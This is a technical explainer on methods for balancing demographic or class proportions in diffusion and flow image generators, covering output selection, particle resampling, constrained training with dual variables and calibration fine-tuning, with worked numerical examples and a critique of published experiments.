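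This requires knowing the model's output shares, which users of commercial image generators usually don't. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, present an algorithm that works without them. It first draws the list of groups to return, as if by tossing a coin for each image, and then generates images until it can fill the list. In the 80/20 example, a single image takes 3.125 generations on average: 1.25 if the coin picks A and 5 if it picks B. For long lists, the average per image falls towards 2.5. They prove that, for large requests, no method that hits the target exactly without knowing the output shares can use fewer generations, to first order.

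The coin tosses make the images independent of each other. With a fixed quota, a request for two images always returns one from each group, whereas independent draws return two from the same group half the time. Jiang and colleagues give the example of testing a face recognition system on pairs of synthetic faces, where matching only each group's overall share can give a less accurate estimate of how often the system confuses two people.

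Stopping early takes less compute. With two generations per returned image instead of 2.5, B would reach about 40%. A second algorithm from Jiang and colleagues lets the user choose how far from the target the results may be. In their tests on current image generators, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, selection could still help when the models did not follow a prompt that named the desired group.

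Selection depends heavily on the accuracy of the attribute classifier. With the error-prone classifier from the earlier example, about 30% of the images labelled B are really A, so if half the selected images were labelled B, only 36% of the whole selection would truly be B. A developer who knew the error rates could instead select about 70% labelled B to bring the true share to 50%.

Importance resampling is a variant in which the developer generates a pool of, say, 1,000 images, weights each by its density ratio, and draws from the pool with probabilities proportional to the weights. With 800 images of A at 0.625 and 200 of B at 2.5, both groups have a total weight of 500, so half of the draws are B. The weights can come from the classifier that separates reference images from biased ones, so the method works without group labels. The method is inexact for small pools. An image drawn from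 a pool of ten would be B only about 45% of the time, partly because 11% of such pools contain no B at all. When the developer draws many images, the same image of B can come up more than once. If the developer forbids repeats, a pool of 1,000 yields at most about 400 balanced images, which is again 2.5 generations per image.

### Resampling half-finished images

Discarding finished images wastes computation, so a developer can also select images partway through denoising. This method denoises many images in parallel and pauses at a chosen noise level. It then assigns a weight to each partly denoised image, or particle, and uses the weights to draw a new set of the same size. The new set contains copies of particles with high weights and omits many with low weights. The copies develop differently because each denoising step adds fresh noise. Unlike methods that steer by gradients, this one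 leaves the denoising steps unchanged.

The time-dependent density ratio can serve as the weight. In the one-pixel example at $a=0.60$, it is 0.77 for a typical image of A and 1.44 for a typical image of B. Resampling with these weights gives the noisy images the distribution they would have in a 50/50 model. But the denoiser still comes from the 80/20 model, so without further resampling only about 30% of the images would end up as B. The developer has to resample again at lower noise levels, each time weighting a particle by the change in its ratio since the previous round. With exact ratios and many particles, B's share of the finished images reaches 50%.

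Resampling early, near pure noise, has almost no effect because all the ratios are close to 1, but copies made late in the process come out looking alike. With 100 particles, about 20 would have become B without any correction, so late resampling gets the proportions right by filling 50 places with the descendants of about 20 images.

### Rare groups and poor minority images

Selecting finished images becomes impractical when a group is very rare, and it cannot work when the model never produces the group. The number of generations needed per kept image is the largest ratio of target share to output share among the groups. For an even split, that is 50 generations if a group's output share is 1% and 500 if it is 0.1%. In Gupta and Brown's audit, 98% of the pilots generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were men, so an even split would take about 25 generations per kept image. Kim and colleagues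 found in *Stay Fair!* that raising the guidance scale, which users can set, pushes ordinary models further towards the majority group. If this lowered group B's share from 20% to 10%, each kept image would take 5 generations instead of 2.5.

Selecting outputs by group also cannot improve the images of the minority group B, because that requires changing the model. If the model renders B badly or has memorised a few examples of it, a balanced selection contains more of those bad or memorised images. Filtering for quality as well would remove the worst ones, but it would take more computation and change the distribution within each group.

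## Training under constraints on the distance to minority data

Reweighting and resampling require the developer to decide in advance how much each image should count. In the method of Khalafi and colleagues, the developer instead limits how far the model may be from each underrepresented group, and training adjusts the weights to meet these limits. For each group, the developer supplies a minority set, which contains only images from that group.

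### A limit for each minority group

Write $p$ for the distribution of the training data, $q$ for the model's distribution and $p_i$ for the distribution behind minority set $i$. Training then solves

$$\min_q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q)\le b_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,m$$

The objective is the same as in ordinary training. Each constraint sets an upper bound $b_i$ on the divergence from one minority group to the model. The divergences compare whole denoising paths, meaning the clean image and all its noisy versions. For an ideal model, they equal the divergences computed on clean images alone, because every image goes through the same noising process.

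In the 80/20 example, the minority set contains images of B. If a model renders both groups perfectly and B makes up a share $s$ of its outputs, its density on the images of B is $s$ times B's own density. The divergence is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_B\,\|\,q)=\ln\frac1s$$

For the uncorrected model, with $s=0.2$, this is $\ln 5\approx1.61$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A bound of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ forces B's share up to at least 50%. Any bound above $\ln 5$ has no effect, since ordinary training already satisfies it. Among models with at least 50% B, the one closest to the data has exactly 50%, and its divergence from the data is about 0.19 nats.

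A bound sets a minimum share but no maximum. If B already made up 60% of the data, a bound of $\ln 2$ would leave it at 60%. A developer can set bounds for several groups at once as long as the minimum shares, $e^{-b_i}$, add up to less than 1.

The order of the two distributions in the constraint matters. If it were reversed, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_B)$ would be infinite for any model that ever produced an image of A, so only a model with 100% B could satisfy the constraint. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which limits on the divergence from given distributions to the model lead to a weighted mixture of those distributions, while limits on the divergence from the model to those distributions lead to a weighted product. A product is useless for groups that do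 not overlap, because it is zero everywhere.

### Why the optimum is a mixture

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier, the dual variable $\lambda_i\ge0$, to each constraint and add the result to the objective. This gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(q,\lambda)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q)-b_i\big)$$

If a model violates constraint $i$, the Lagrangian rises without limit as $\lambda_i$ grows. The original problem is therefore to find the model whose maximum Lagrangian over all $\lambda$ is smallest. The dual problem reverses the order by first minimising the Lagrangian over models for each fixed $\lambda$, which gives a function $g(\lambda)$, and then maximising $g$. In general, the dual problem's value can be lower than the original's, and the difference is called the duality gap. Here the gap is zero because the KL divergence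 is convex in the model's distribution. The proof also assumes that at least one model satisfies every constraint with strict inequality.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the best model follows in two lines. As in ordinary training, the only part of the objective that depends on the model is $-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q]$. The same is true of each constraint, so with $\Lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i$,

$$L(q,\lambda)=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q]-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\log q]=\text{constant}-(1+\Lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{mix}}}[\log q]$$

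$$p_{\mathrm{mix}}=\frac{p+\sum_i\lambda_i\,p_i}{1+\Lambda}$$

Minimising the last expression is ordinary training on a different collection, and ideally gives $q=p_{\mathrm{mix}}$. Khalafi and colleagues prove that, with the best $\lambda$, this mixture also solves the constrained problem. The ideal constrained model is therefore the one a developer would get by adding the right amount of minority data and training as usual.

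In the 80/20 example, B's share of the mixture is $(0.2+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. When $\lambda=0.6$, this share is 50%, and the mixture is 62.5% ordinary training data and 37.5% images from the minority set. The next table shows how the solution changes with the bound.

| Bound $b$ (nats) | Share of B | Dual variable $\lambda$ | Divergence from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 ($\ln 5$) or more | 20% | 0 | 0 |
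| 1.10 ($\ln 3$) | 33% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.69 ($\ln 2$) | 50% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.29 | 75% | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 7 | 1.36 |

The dual variable also measures how quickly the model's distance from the data grows as the constraint tightens. At the 50/50 solution, lowering the bound by 0.01 nats moves the model about 0.006 nats further from the data.

### From a bound to a share

A second theorem from Khalafi and colleagues links bounds to weights directly. It assumes that the data and the minority distributions have no images in common, and gives

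$$\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\Lambda}=e^{-b_i}$$

A minority set is normally part of the data, so this assumption fails in the case the method is meant for. With a bound of $\ln 2$, the formula gives $\lambda=1$ in the 80/20 example. The mixture would then be half ordinary data and half minority set, which comes to 60% B instead of 50%. Khalafi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in a remark and say that the derivation for this case is similar, but they leave it out. For minority groups that are separate parts of the data with shares $f_i$, the mixture formula gives

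$$\frac{f_i+\lambda_i}{1+\Lambda}=e^{-b_i}$$

whenever constraint $i$ has an effect. This returns the 0.6 in the table. The mixture theorem itself does not need separate distributions, and the training procedure finds $\lambda$ without using either formula, so the gap matters mainly to someone who wants to predict the shares from the bounds.

More seriously, nobody can compute these divergences for real images. Training measures a denoising loss, and a group's loss depends both on how well the model covers the group and on the group's entropy (roughly, how varied its images are). *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) explains that the lowest loss any model can reach is typically above zero, depends on the dataset and is unknown in advance. To require 50% B, a developer would have to estimate this lowest loss for B and set the bound 0.69 nats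 above it. If the estimate were off by 0.2 nats, B's minimum share would be 41% or 61% instead.

Raising B's share from 20% to 50% lowers B's divergence by only 0.92 nats per image, however many pixels the image has. Flaws in how the model renders B also count toward the bound. If they add 0.3 nats that further training does not remove, B's share would have to reach 67%, rather than 50%, to meet a bound of $\ln 2$. If they add more than 0.69 nats, no share would be enough.

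Khalafi and colleagues point out that equal bounds on the loss also favour varied, high-entropy groups. If group C's entropy is 0.5 nats higher than group B's, the same bound on the loss gives C a minimum share 1.65 times as large. The minimum shares would be equal if the developer could set equal bounds on the divergences instead, because the entropies would cancel.

### The training loop

Finding the best $\lambda$ means climbing the function $g(\lambda)$. Its slope in the direction of $\lambda_i$ is the amount by which the current best model violates constraint $i$, so the loop raises $\lambda_i$ while the model is too far from the minority set and lowers it otherwise. In full:

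1. Start with every $\lambda_i$ at zero, which is ordinary training.
2. Draw one batch from the training data and one from each minority set, add noise, and calculate the denoising losses $\ell$ and $\ell_i$.
3. Update the network to reduce $\ell+\sum_i\lambda_i\ell_i$.
4. After a few such updates, change each dual variable to $\lambda_i+\eta\,(\ell_i-\tilde b_i)$, or to zero if this is negative.
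5. Repeat from step 2.

Here $\tilde b_i$ is the bound expressed as a loss, and the dual learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the dual variables change. In theory, the network should reach the best model for the current $\lambda$ before each dual update. In practice, Khalafi and colleagues make two network updates per dual update and say the results depend little on this number as long as it is above one.

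The 80/20 example illustrates the loop, assuming the network fits each mixture perfectly and the divergence itself is available. At the start, B's divergence exceeds the bound of $\ln 2$ by 0.92. With $\eta=0.5$, the first dual update raises $\lambda$ to 0.46 and B's share from 20% to 45%. The violation is now only 0.10, so the next two updates are smaller, raising B's share to 47% and then 48%. The share approaches 50% as $\lambda$ approaches 0.6.

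The dual updates add almost no computation, because they reuse losses already computed for the network updates. Generating images takes no longer than with an ordinary model. Khalafi and colleagues describe the training as about as efficient as usual, with a little more memory needed for the extra batches. But the extra batches also require more computation. If each of three minority sets contributes a batch of 64 alongside a main batch of 128, every network update processes 320 images instead of 128.

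*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) updates the dual variables later, during generation, so that the sampler can react to a violation immediately.

### How close the trained model comes

The argument for a zero duality gap assumes that the model can be any distribution. A neural network can represent only some distributions, and the problem is not convex in the network's parameters. The dual function $g$ is still concave, so the loop can find the best dual variables for the network, but they may differ from the best ones when any distribution is allowed.

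Khalafi and colleagues bound the resulting error. Their measure is total variation, which limits how far any group's share can be from its share in the ideal mixture. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

$$\frac{d^2\log^3T}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\frac{8mR\,(1+\Lambda)\,\nu}{\mu}}+\sqrt d\,(\log^2T)\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{score}},\qquad \mu=\left(\frac{\sigma}{1+\Lambda}\right)^2$$

The first term comes from denoising in a finite number of steps $T$, and $d$ is the number of pixel values in an image. The second reflects the limits of the network. It contains the number of constraints $m$, a bound $R$ on the size of the score functions, and the largest error $\nu$ with which the network can approximate any of them. The third term contains $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{score}}$, the error of the trained score. In the formula for $\mu$, $\Lambda$ is the larger of the ideal and the trained totals. Another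 theorem covers the practical loop and adds errors for incomplete network training and for the size of the dual steps.

The proof assumes that some model strictly satisfies all the constraints and that pixel values are bounded. It also assumes that the score error stays below $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{score}}$ for every mixture, and that the constraints are independent enough for $\sigma$ to be positive. This last assumption would fail, for example, if two minority sets had the same distribution.

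At realistic sizes, the bound is too large to be a useful numerical guarantee. For digit images with 784 pixels and 1,000 steps, the first term alone is about 6 million before the unknown constant, while total variation cannot exceed 1. The formula is more informative about how errors grow. The second term is proportional to $(1+\Lambda)^{1.5}$, so the guarantee weakens as the correction gets stronger. This term is about 11 times as large for a dual variable of 7 (90% B) as for 0.6 (50% B).

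The theorem also assumes that each minority distribution is known, but a developer has only a sample from it. Khalafi and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that more theoretical work is needed on how much data such training requires. Ding (2026) lists generalisation as an open challenge in *Controllable Generative Diffusion Models*, a talk on the same line of research. If a minority set contains only a few dozen photographs, the network could satisfy the constraint by memorising them, and a developer could not detect this from the error bound.

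### The relaxed version

Because suitable bounds are hard to choose, the fairness experiments do not use any. They use a technique called resilient constrained learning, which lets the model exceed a constraint by some amount at a cost. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives what happens when the cost is quadratic. The best amount of excess is proportional to the dual variable, so the developer can leave the excess out of the calculation and add one term to the dual update. In the version that Khalafi and colleagues use, the bounds are zero and the update becomes

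$$\lambda_i\;\leftarrow\;\big[\lambda_i+\eta\,(\ell_i-2\gamma\lambda_i)\big]_+$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The dual variable stops changing when the two terms in the inner brackets are equal:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\ell_i}{2\gamma}$$

At that point the method is a form of weighting in which each minority set's weight is its loss divided by a constant that the developer chose. Training this way has the same stationary points as adding $\ell_i^2/(4\gamma)$ to the ordinary loss for each minority set.

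The mixture theorem still describes the ideal model for the resulting $\lambda$, but a stated bound no longer corresponds to a minimum share. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which studies constraints when fine-tuning language models, shows that relaxation with a quadratic penalty recovers the original constrained problem as the penalty for an excess grows without limit. Here that corresponds to letting $\gamma$ shrink to zero. But the original constraint would require a denoising loss of zero, which no model can normally reach, so $\lambda$ would keep growing and the outputs would approach 100% B. The developer has to find a $\gamma$ that makes $\lambda$ stop growing at a suitable value.

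Suppose that B's loss in the 80/20 example is 0.02. A penalty of $\gamma=0.0167$ then gives $\lambda=0.6$ and an even split. If B's images were harder to denoise and the loss were 0.04, the same penalty would give $\lambda=1.2$ and 64% B. With a loss of 0.01, B would reach only 38%. No step of the loop measures how often the model generates B. B's share affects the loss only slightly, so the loop is unlikely to reduce B's weight when B becomes too common.

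A weight that follows the loss can be useful because a model often learns a rare group poorly, and the high loss then gives that group more influence on training without any further decision by the developer. With several minority groups, one value of $\gamma$ sets all the weights. But a group's loss can also depend on how intricate its images are, which is not a reason to show the group more or less often. Khalafi and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that constraints and weights are related but that bounds are easier to interpret. Bounds have this advantage when the developer can state a meaningful one, but it is lost in the fairness experiments.

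The dual variable also takes time to settle. If the loss stays constant, each dual update closes a fraction $2\eta\gamma$ of the gap between the variable and the value where it would settle. In the experiments, this fraction is 1.8% for the digits and 0.1% for the faces, so closing half the gap for the faces would take almost 700 dual updates. The final weight can therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the penalty.

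### Digits, faces and objects

Khalafi and colleagues tested the relaxed method on three datasets. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they made three digits rare by removing some of their images. They did the same to three of ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects and animals. They left CelebA unchanged because men were already a minority, with 42% of its faces labelled male. The table gives the sizes they list and the FID scores.

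| Dataset | Minority groups | Training images | Minority set | FID, unconstrained | FID, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4, 5 and 7 | 31,000 | 5,000 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| CelebA | men | 12,500 | 500 | 19.6 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | cassette player, French horn, golf ball | 2,000 | 64 | 36.0 | 27.3 |

The ImageNet models were latent diffusion models, which, like Stable Diffusion, remove noise from a compressed version of the image. For each score, the researchers compared 15,000 generated images with a balanced reference, which was either the full MNIST collection or a subset of CelebA or ImageNet with equal numbers from each class. They also used classifiers to count how often each class appeared. On all three datasets, the counts, shown as bar charts, were more even with constraints.

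The method therefore moves the proportions in the intended direction, on compressed images as well as on pixels. It is less clear how much of the FID improvement comes from this shift, because better individual images would also lower the score.

The CelebA result is the hardest to explain by proportions alone. A model that matched its training data would need to move only eight percentage points to reach 50/50, yet FID fell by 8.0. When Kim and colleagues tested their time-dependent density ratio on CelebA, a larger correction of 14 points of total variation came with a fall in FID of only 1.15. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and numbers of images, but it suggests that the unconstrained model was much more skewed than its data, or that the constrained run also produced better images for some other reason.

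One such reason could be that the constrained models trained for longer. On ImageNet, the constrained run started from the finished unconstrained model to save time, so it had the benefit of both runs. On CelebA, each update used a minority batch of 128 in addition to the main batch of 256. A fair comparison would give the unconstrained model the same number of additional updates and images.

It is also unclear what the figure of 5,000 images refers to, and Khalafi and colleagues do not explain it. If each of the three minority digits had 5,000 images in a collection of 31,000, the other seven digits would have only about 2,300 each, so the three would not be minorities. If 5,000 is the total for all three, each rare digit has about 1,700 images and each common one about 3,700.

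For CelebA, the minority set contains 500 of roughly 5,250 men. An even split between men and women needs a dual variable of 0.16. If the 500 photographs are also in the main collection, each then counts five times as much as any other image. The additional men in the outputs would resemble those 500, so the choice of photographs matters, as it does for a reference set.

The ImageNet sets are smaller still. If each rare class has 64 images, the other seven average 258, and each rare image must count about four times as much as a common one for the classes to have equal shares. A minority batch also has 64 images, enough to hold an entire set, so the same photographs can contribute to every update. Khalafi and colleagues report neither recall nor a search for near-copies of the training images, either of which would help to show whether the model learned the class or memorised the photographs.

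### Batch size and the missing baselines

In a separate test on an unbalanced version of MNIST, Khalafi and colleagues changed only the batch sizes of the constrained method.

| Main batch | Minority batch | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 16.6 |
| 128 | 16 | 16.7 |
| 64 | 64 | 20.6 |
| 128 | 64 | 20.2 |

The difference of about 4 points is larger than the 2.5-point improvement from the constraints in the main MNIST experiment. Khalafi and colleagues attribute it to the ratio between the batch sizes and recommend a main batch much larger than the minority batch. But the size of the minority batch itself seems to be the cause, because in their results doubling the main batch doubles the ratio but barely changes FID, whereas the smaller minority batch is better in both cases.

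One possible cause is that the loss formula, as printed, adds up the errors in a batch without dividing by the batch size. If the code does the same, going from 16 to 64 minority images makes the minority's loss four times as large, and with it the dual variable. The batch size would then be another hidden setting for the strength of the correction. Batch sizes of 128 and 64 gave 13.4 in the main experiment but 20.2 here, so the two tests must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the number of images removed.

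None of the results have error bars, and the only baseline in the fairness experiments is a model with no correction. Khalafi and colleagues say that their formulation, unlike importance weighting, gives an optimal trade-off between the data and the desired distribution, but they did not test a weighted or resampled model. Their own theorem implies that an ordinary model trained on the same images, with the minority images drawn more often by the right factor, would have the same ideal distribution as the constrained one. If it also matched the constrained model's FID with the same number of updates, the improvement would be due to the extra minority data, and the dual variables would only determine how much to add.

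## Fine-tuning a trained model to fixed group proportions

A developer who wants to correct an existing model may have neither its training data nor a minority set. Generating images and counting the groups with an attribute classifier is still possible, and that is enough to set the proportions directly. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, look for the model closest to the base model among all those with the target proportions:

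$$\min_q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{base}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[h(x)]=h^*$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the base model's distribution, $q$ is the fine-tuned model's, $h(x)$ is a number computed from each image $x$, and $h^*$ is the target average of $h$. In the 80/20 example, $h$ is 1 for an image of B and 0 for an image of A, so its average is B's share of the outputs, and the target is $h^*=0.5$. With more groups, $h$ is a list with one such entry per group.

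This is an expectation constraint because it fixes an average over all outputs. Most reward-based fine-tuning scores each image separately, but whether another image of B helps depends on whether B makes up less than 50% of the outputs.

### Exponential tilting

If $q$ can be any distribution, the problem has an exact solution. Attach a multiplier $\alpha$ to the constraint, as in the Lagrangian for minority sets, and set the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero. This gives $\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)}=\alpha h(x)+\text{constant}$, so

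$$q(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)\,e^{\alpha h(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This operation is called exponential tilting. The developer chooses $\alpha$ so that the average of $h$ comes out at $h^*$.

In the 80/20 example, tilting multiplies the probability of every B image by $e^\alpha$ and leaves the A images alone before normalising. B's share becomes $0.2e^\alpha/(0.8+0.2e^\alpha)$, which equals 0.5 when $e^\alpha=4$, so $\alpha=\ln4\approx1.39$. Since $Z=0.8+0.2\times4=1.6$, each image of A ends up 0.625 times as likely as before and each image of B 2.5 times as likely. These are the density ratios from importance weighting. The divergence from the base model is

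$$\alpha h^*-\ln Z=0.693-0.470\approx0.22\text{ nats}$$

Tilting multiplies the probability of every image in a group by the same factor, so the distribution within each group stays the same. Changing the within-group distributions would increase the divergence without helping to meet the constraint. Tilting also cannot create a group that the base model never generates, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero.

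For a diffusion model, the tilt also determines the ideal score. Smith and colleagues explain that the best fine-tuned model changes how often each final image occurs but keeps the denoising paths that lead to it, provided the starting noise is independent of the final image. In the 80/20 example, this adds $\nabla\log(1+3w_B(x_t))$ to the score, where $w_B(x_t)$ is the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ belongs to B under the base model. The added term equals the correction that Kim and colleagues compute from their time-dependent density ratio.

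Errors in the attribute classifier change the solution, because the constraint applies to the measured share. With the classifier from the measurement example, tilting raises B's measured share to 50% but its true share to only 36%, the same as selecting finished images by those labels. Images of A that the classifier mistakes for B rise from 8% of the outputs to 15%. The tilted model diverges from the original by just 0.12 nats, so the closest model that satisfies the measured constraint does so partly by producing more images that the classifier mislabels as B. The earlier estimate of 47% for B's true share assumed that the classifier's error rates would stay the same during tuning.

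### The order of the two distributions

Training on minority sets minimises the divergence from the data to the model, while calibration minimises the divergence from the model to the base model. In the 80/20 example, both lead to the same 50/50 distribution. The divergence is 0.19 nats from the 80/20 distribution to the 50/50 one, and 0.22 nats in the other direction. Other errors affect the two methods very differently.

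Suppose fine-tuning also removes a rare kind of image that makes up 10% of group B. The divergence from the data to the model becomes infinite, but the divergence from the model to the base model rises only from 0.22 to 0.28 nats. Calibration therefore offers little protection against losing variety within a group, though it strongly discourages generating images that the base model would never produce. A developer who uses calibration should check recall for each group.

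Putting the model first is practical because the average then runs over the model's own outputs, which the developer can generate without training data. In a language-model test of gender in children's stories, Smith and colleagues compared one of their algorithms with an earlier method that aims at the same tilted distribution but uses the reverse order. The earlier method did only slightly worse at the same distance from the base model.

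### A penalty for missing the target

A neural network cannot represent every distribution, and nobody can compute these averages exactly. Smith and colleagues therefore offer two losses that approximate the constrained problem. CGM-relax replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{relax}}=\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_{q}[h(x)]-h^*\big\rVert^2+\rho\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{base}})$$

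The setting $\rho$ determines how strongly the loss holds the model near the base model. The ideal solution is again a tilt, with $\alpha=\frac{2}{\rho}\big(h^*-\mathbb{E}_q[h]\big)$. This parameter is zero if the model meets the target exactly, so the penalty always leaves some of the imbalance in place. For the 80/20 example, solving the equation gives:

| $\rho$ | Share of B | $\alpha$ | Divergence from base model (nats) |
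|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 49.3% | 1.36 | 0.21 |
| approaching 0 | 50% | 1.39 | 0.22 |

Each training step generates a batch of images, classifies them and estimates both terms of the loss. Random variation between batches makes the squared error too large on average. For a perfectly balanced model and a batch of 100 images, the squared error would average 0.0025, as if B's share were off by five percentage points. CGM-relax subtracts an estimate of this excess.

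The update then raises the probability of images that would reduce the loss if they were more common and lowers the probability of the others. It requires the gradient of each image's log-probability under the model, but not the gradient of the classifier, so the classifier can output hard labels. For a diffusion model, the algorithm uses the probability of the whole denoising path, because the probability of the final image is intractable to compute.

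### A reward computed from the tilt

CGM-reward estimates the tilt before training starts. The developer generates $N$ images from the base model and finds the $\hat\alpha$ that would give the weighted sample the right average. For two groups this is

$$\hat\alpha=\ln\frac{h^*(1-\bar y)}{(1-h^*)\,\bar y}$$

where $\bar y$ is B's share of the sample. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{base}})-\hat\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q[h(x)]$$

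which is the divergence from the model to the tilted distribution, apart from a constant. Each image of B earns a reward of 1.39 in the 80/20 example, and an image of A earns nothing. The divergence term keeps B from taking over, and the two balance at 50%.

CGM-reward has no $\rho$ to tune, whereas CGM-relax may require a fine-tuning run for each value tried. But CGM-reward's reward stays fixed, so any error in $\hat\alpha$ carries over to the final model. With 1,000 images from the 80/20 model, the standard error of $\hat\alpha$ is about 0.08, or about two percentage points in B's final share. If B's share of those images were 1%, the standard error would be 0.32, or about eight points.

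Smith and colleagues recommend trying the reward first because it takes less compute, then using the penalty with a full search over $\rho$ if the results are poor.

### Rare groups and many constraints

Both algorithms learn only from images that the model generates, so they work less well for rare groups. If B's share is 0.1%, about 90% of batches of 100 images contain no B at all. Smith and colleagues tested this with a diffusion model that generates single numbers in two clusters, a case in which they knew the ideal answer. When the task was to halve the share of the rarer cluster, both algorithms removed 80–90% of the error at a starting share of 1% but only about half at 0.1%.

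Fine-tuning could raise a rare cluster to 80% from a starting share as low as 0.1%, perhaps because each increase provides more examples for the next step. Below 0.1%, the result of CGM-relax depended on the random seed. It came close to the ideal solution if enough rare samples happened to appear during training, and otherwise stayed at the base model. CGM-reward always stayed at the base model in this range.

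Many simultaneous constraints cause a different problem for CGM-reward. In another simulation, each sample had $k$ independent yes-or-no attributes, and the task was to raise each attribute's frequency from 50% to 80%. With 100,000 samples and more than 30 attributes, there was usually no solution for $\hat\alpha$. Reweighting cannot move an average outside the range of the samples, so at least one sample must have 80% or more of the attributes, and such samples become rarer as $k$ grows. With 50 attributes, only about one sample in 84,000 has at least 40 of them.

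CGM-relax does not need to estimate the tilt. It removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, although it moved further from the base model than necessary. Fixing the proportions of eight combinations of gender and race for one prompt takes only seven constraints, so the limit of about 30 constraints matters mainly when a developer controls many attributes at once.

### A test on animal faces

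The image experiment used TarFlow, a normalizing flow rather than a diffusion model. A normalizing flow turns noise into an image through a reversible function, which makes the probability of each image easy to calculate. For the prompt "wildlife", the model generated too many lions and too few wolves and foxes. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned it towards equal shares of six animals, using GPT o5-mini, an OpenAI model, to label the images. The table gives the shares for their best model, trained with CGM-relax.

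| | Lion | Tiger | Wolf | Fox | Leopard | Cheetah | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.9% | 12.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 27.0% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 16.7% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Target | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

The reported total variation from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. That figure appears to leave out the images labelled as none of the animals, many of which show dogs or cats. Counting them as errors gives about 0.15, so fine-tuning removed roughly half of the imbalance. The shares of wolves and foxes improved most, while the share of tigers moved further from its target.

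FID worsened from 15.9 to 21.0 after fine-tuning. The change in target does not explain this, because the researchers compared the base model with the original wildlife photographs and the fine-tuned model with the same photographs reweighted to equal group shares. The base model's shares were also further from those of its reference set than the fine-tuned model's were from equality, which should have favoured the fine-tuned model. Besides the dogs and cats, some of the fine-tuned model's images blended several animals.

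CGM-reward stayed close to the base model and did not reduce the imbalance. Selecting finished images by the same labels would have reached equal shares with about 6.5 generations per kept image, without changing the images. Fine-tuning avoids the extra generations, but here it reduced quality and still missed the target proportions.

The evidence for diffusion models comes from the simulations and from Genie2, which designs proteins. CGM-relax brought the mix of structures in Genie2's proteins more than four times closer to that of natural proteins, but somewhat more of the designs were unusable. Training took 48 hours on one H100 processor, even though Genie2 has only 15 million parameters and the researchers had cut the denoising steps from 1,000 to 100. Applying the method to a large image generator could take a lot of computing time.

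### Matching images to target labels

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that sends gradients through the classifier instead of estimating them from the probabilities of whole images. For each prompt, the method generates a batch of images and selects which ones should change group.

The classifier gives each image $i$ a list of group probabilities $p^{(i)}$. The method draws the same number of labels $u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(N)}$ at random from the target distribution, then assigns them to the images in the way that requires the least total change:

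$$\sigma^*=\arg\min_\sigma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert p^{(i)}-u^{(\sigma_i)}\big\rVert_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is an assignment of labels to images. Choosing it is a small optimal transport problem, meaning a search for the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total change. Averaging over many random draws gives the probability that each image should receive each label. Each image's most likely label becomes its target, but the loss ignores images where that label's probability is below a threshold (0.8 for gender).

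In the 80/20 example, a typical batch of ten has eight images of A and two of B. With a 50/50 target and a threshold of 0.8, the assignment works out as follows.

| Images, from most to least like B | Current group | Chance of label B | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | B | 99–100% | B |
| 3–4 | A | 83–95% | B |
| 5–6 | A | 38–62% | none |
| 7–10 | A | 0–17% | A |

The loss therefore pushes two images of A to become B and does not act on two borderline images. If the batch had four or five images of B, the loss would not push any image to switch, so the correction weakens near the target. The alignment loss is the average of $-\log p^{(i)}_{y_i}$, where $y_i$ is the target label and images below the threshold count as zero.

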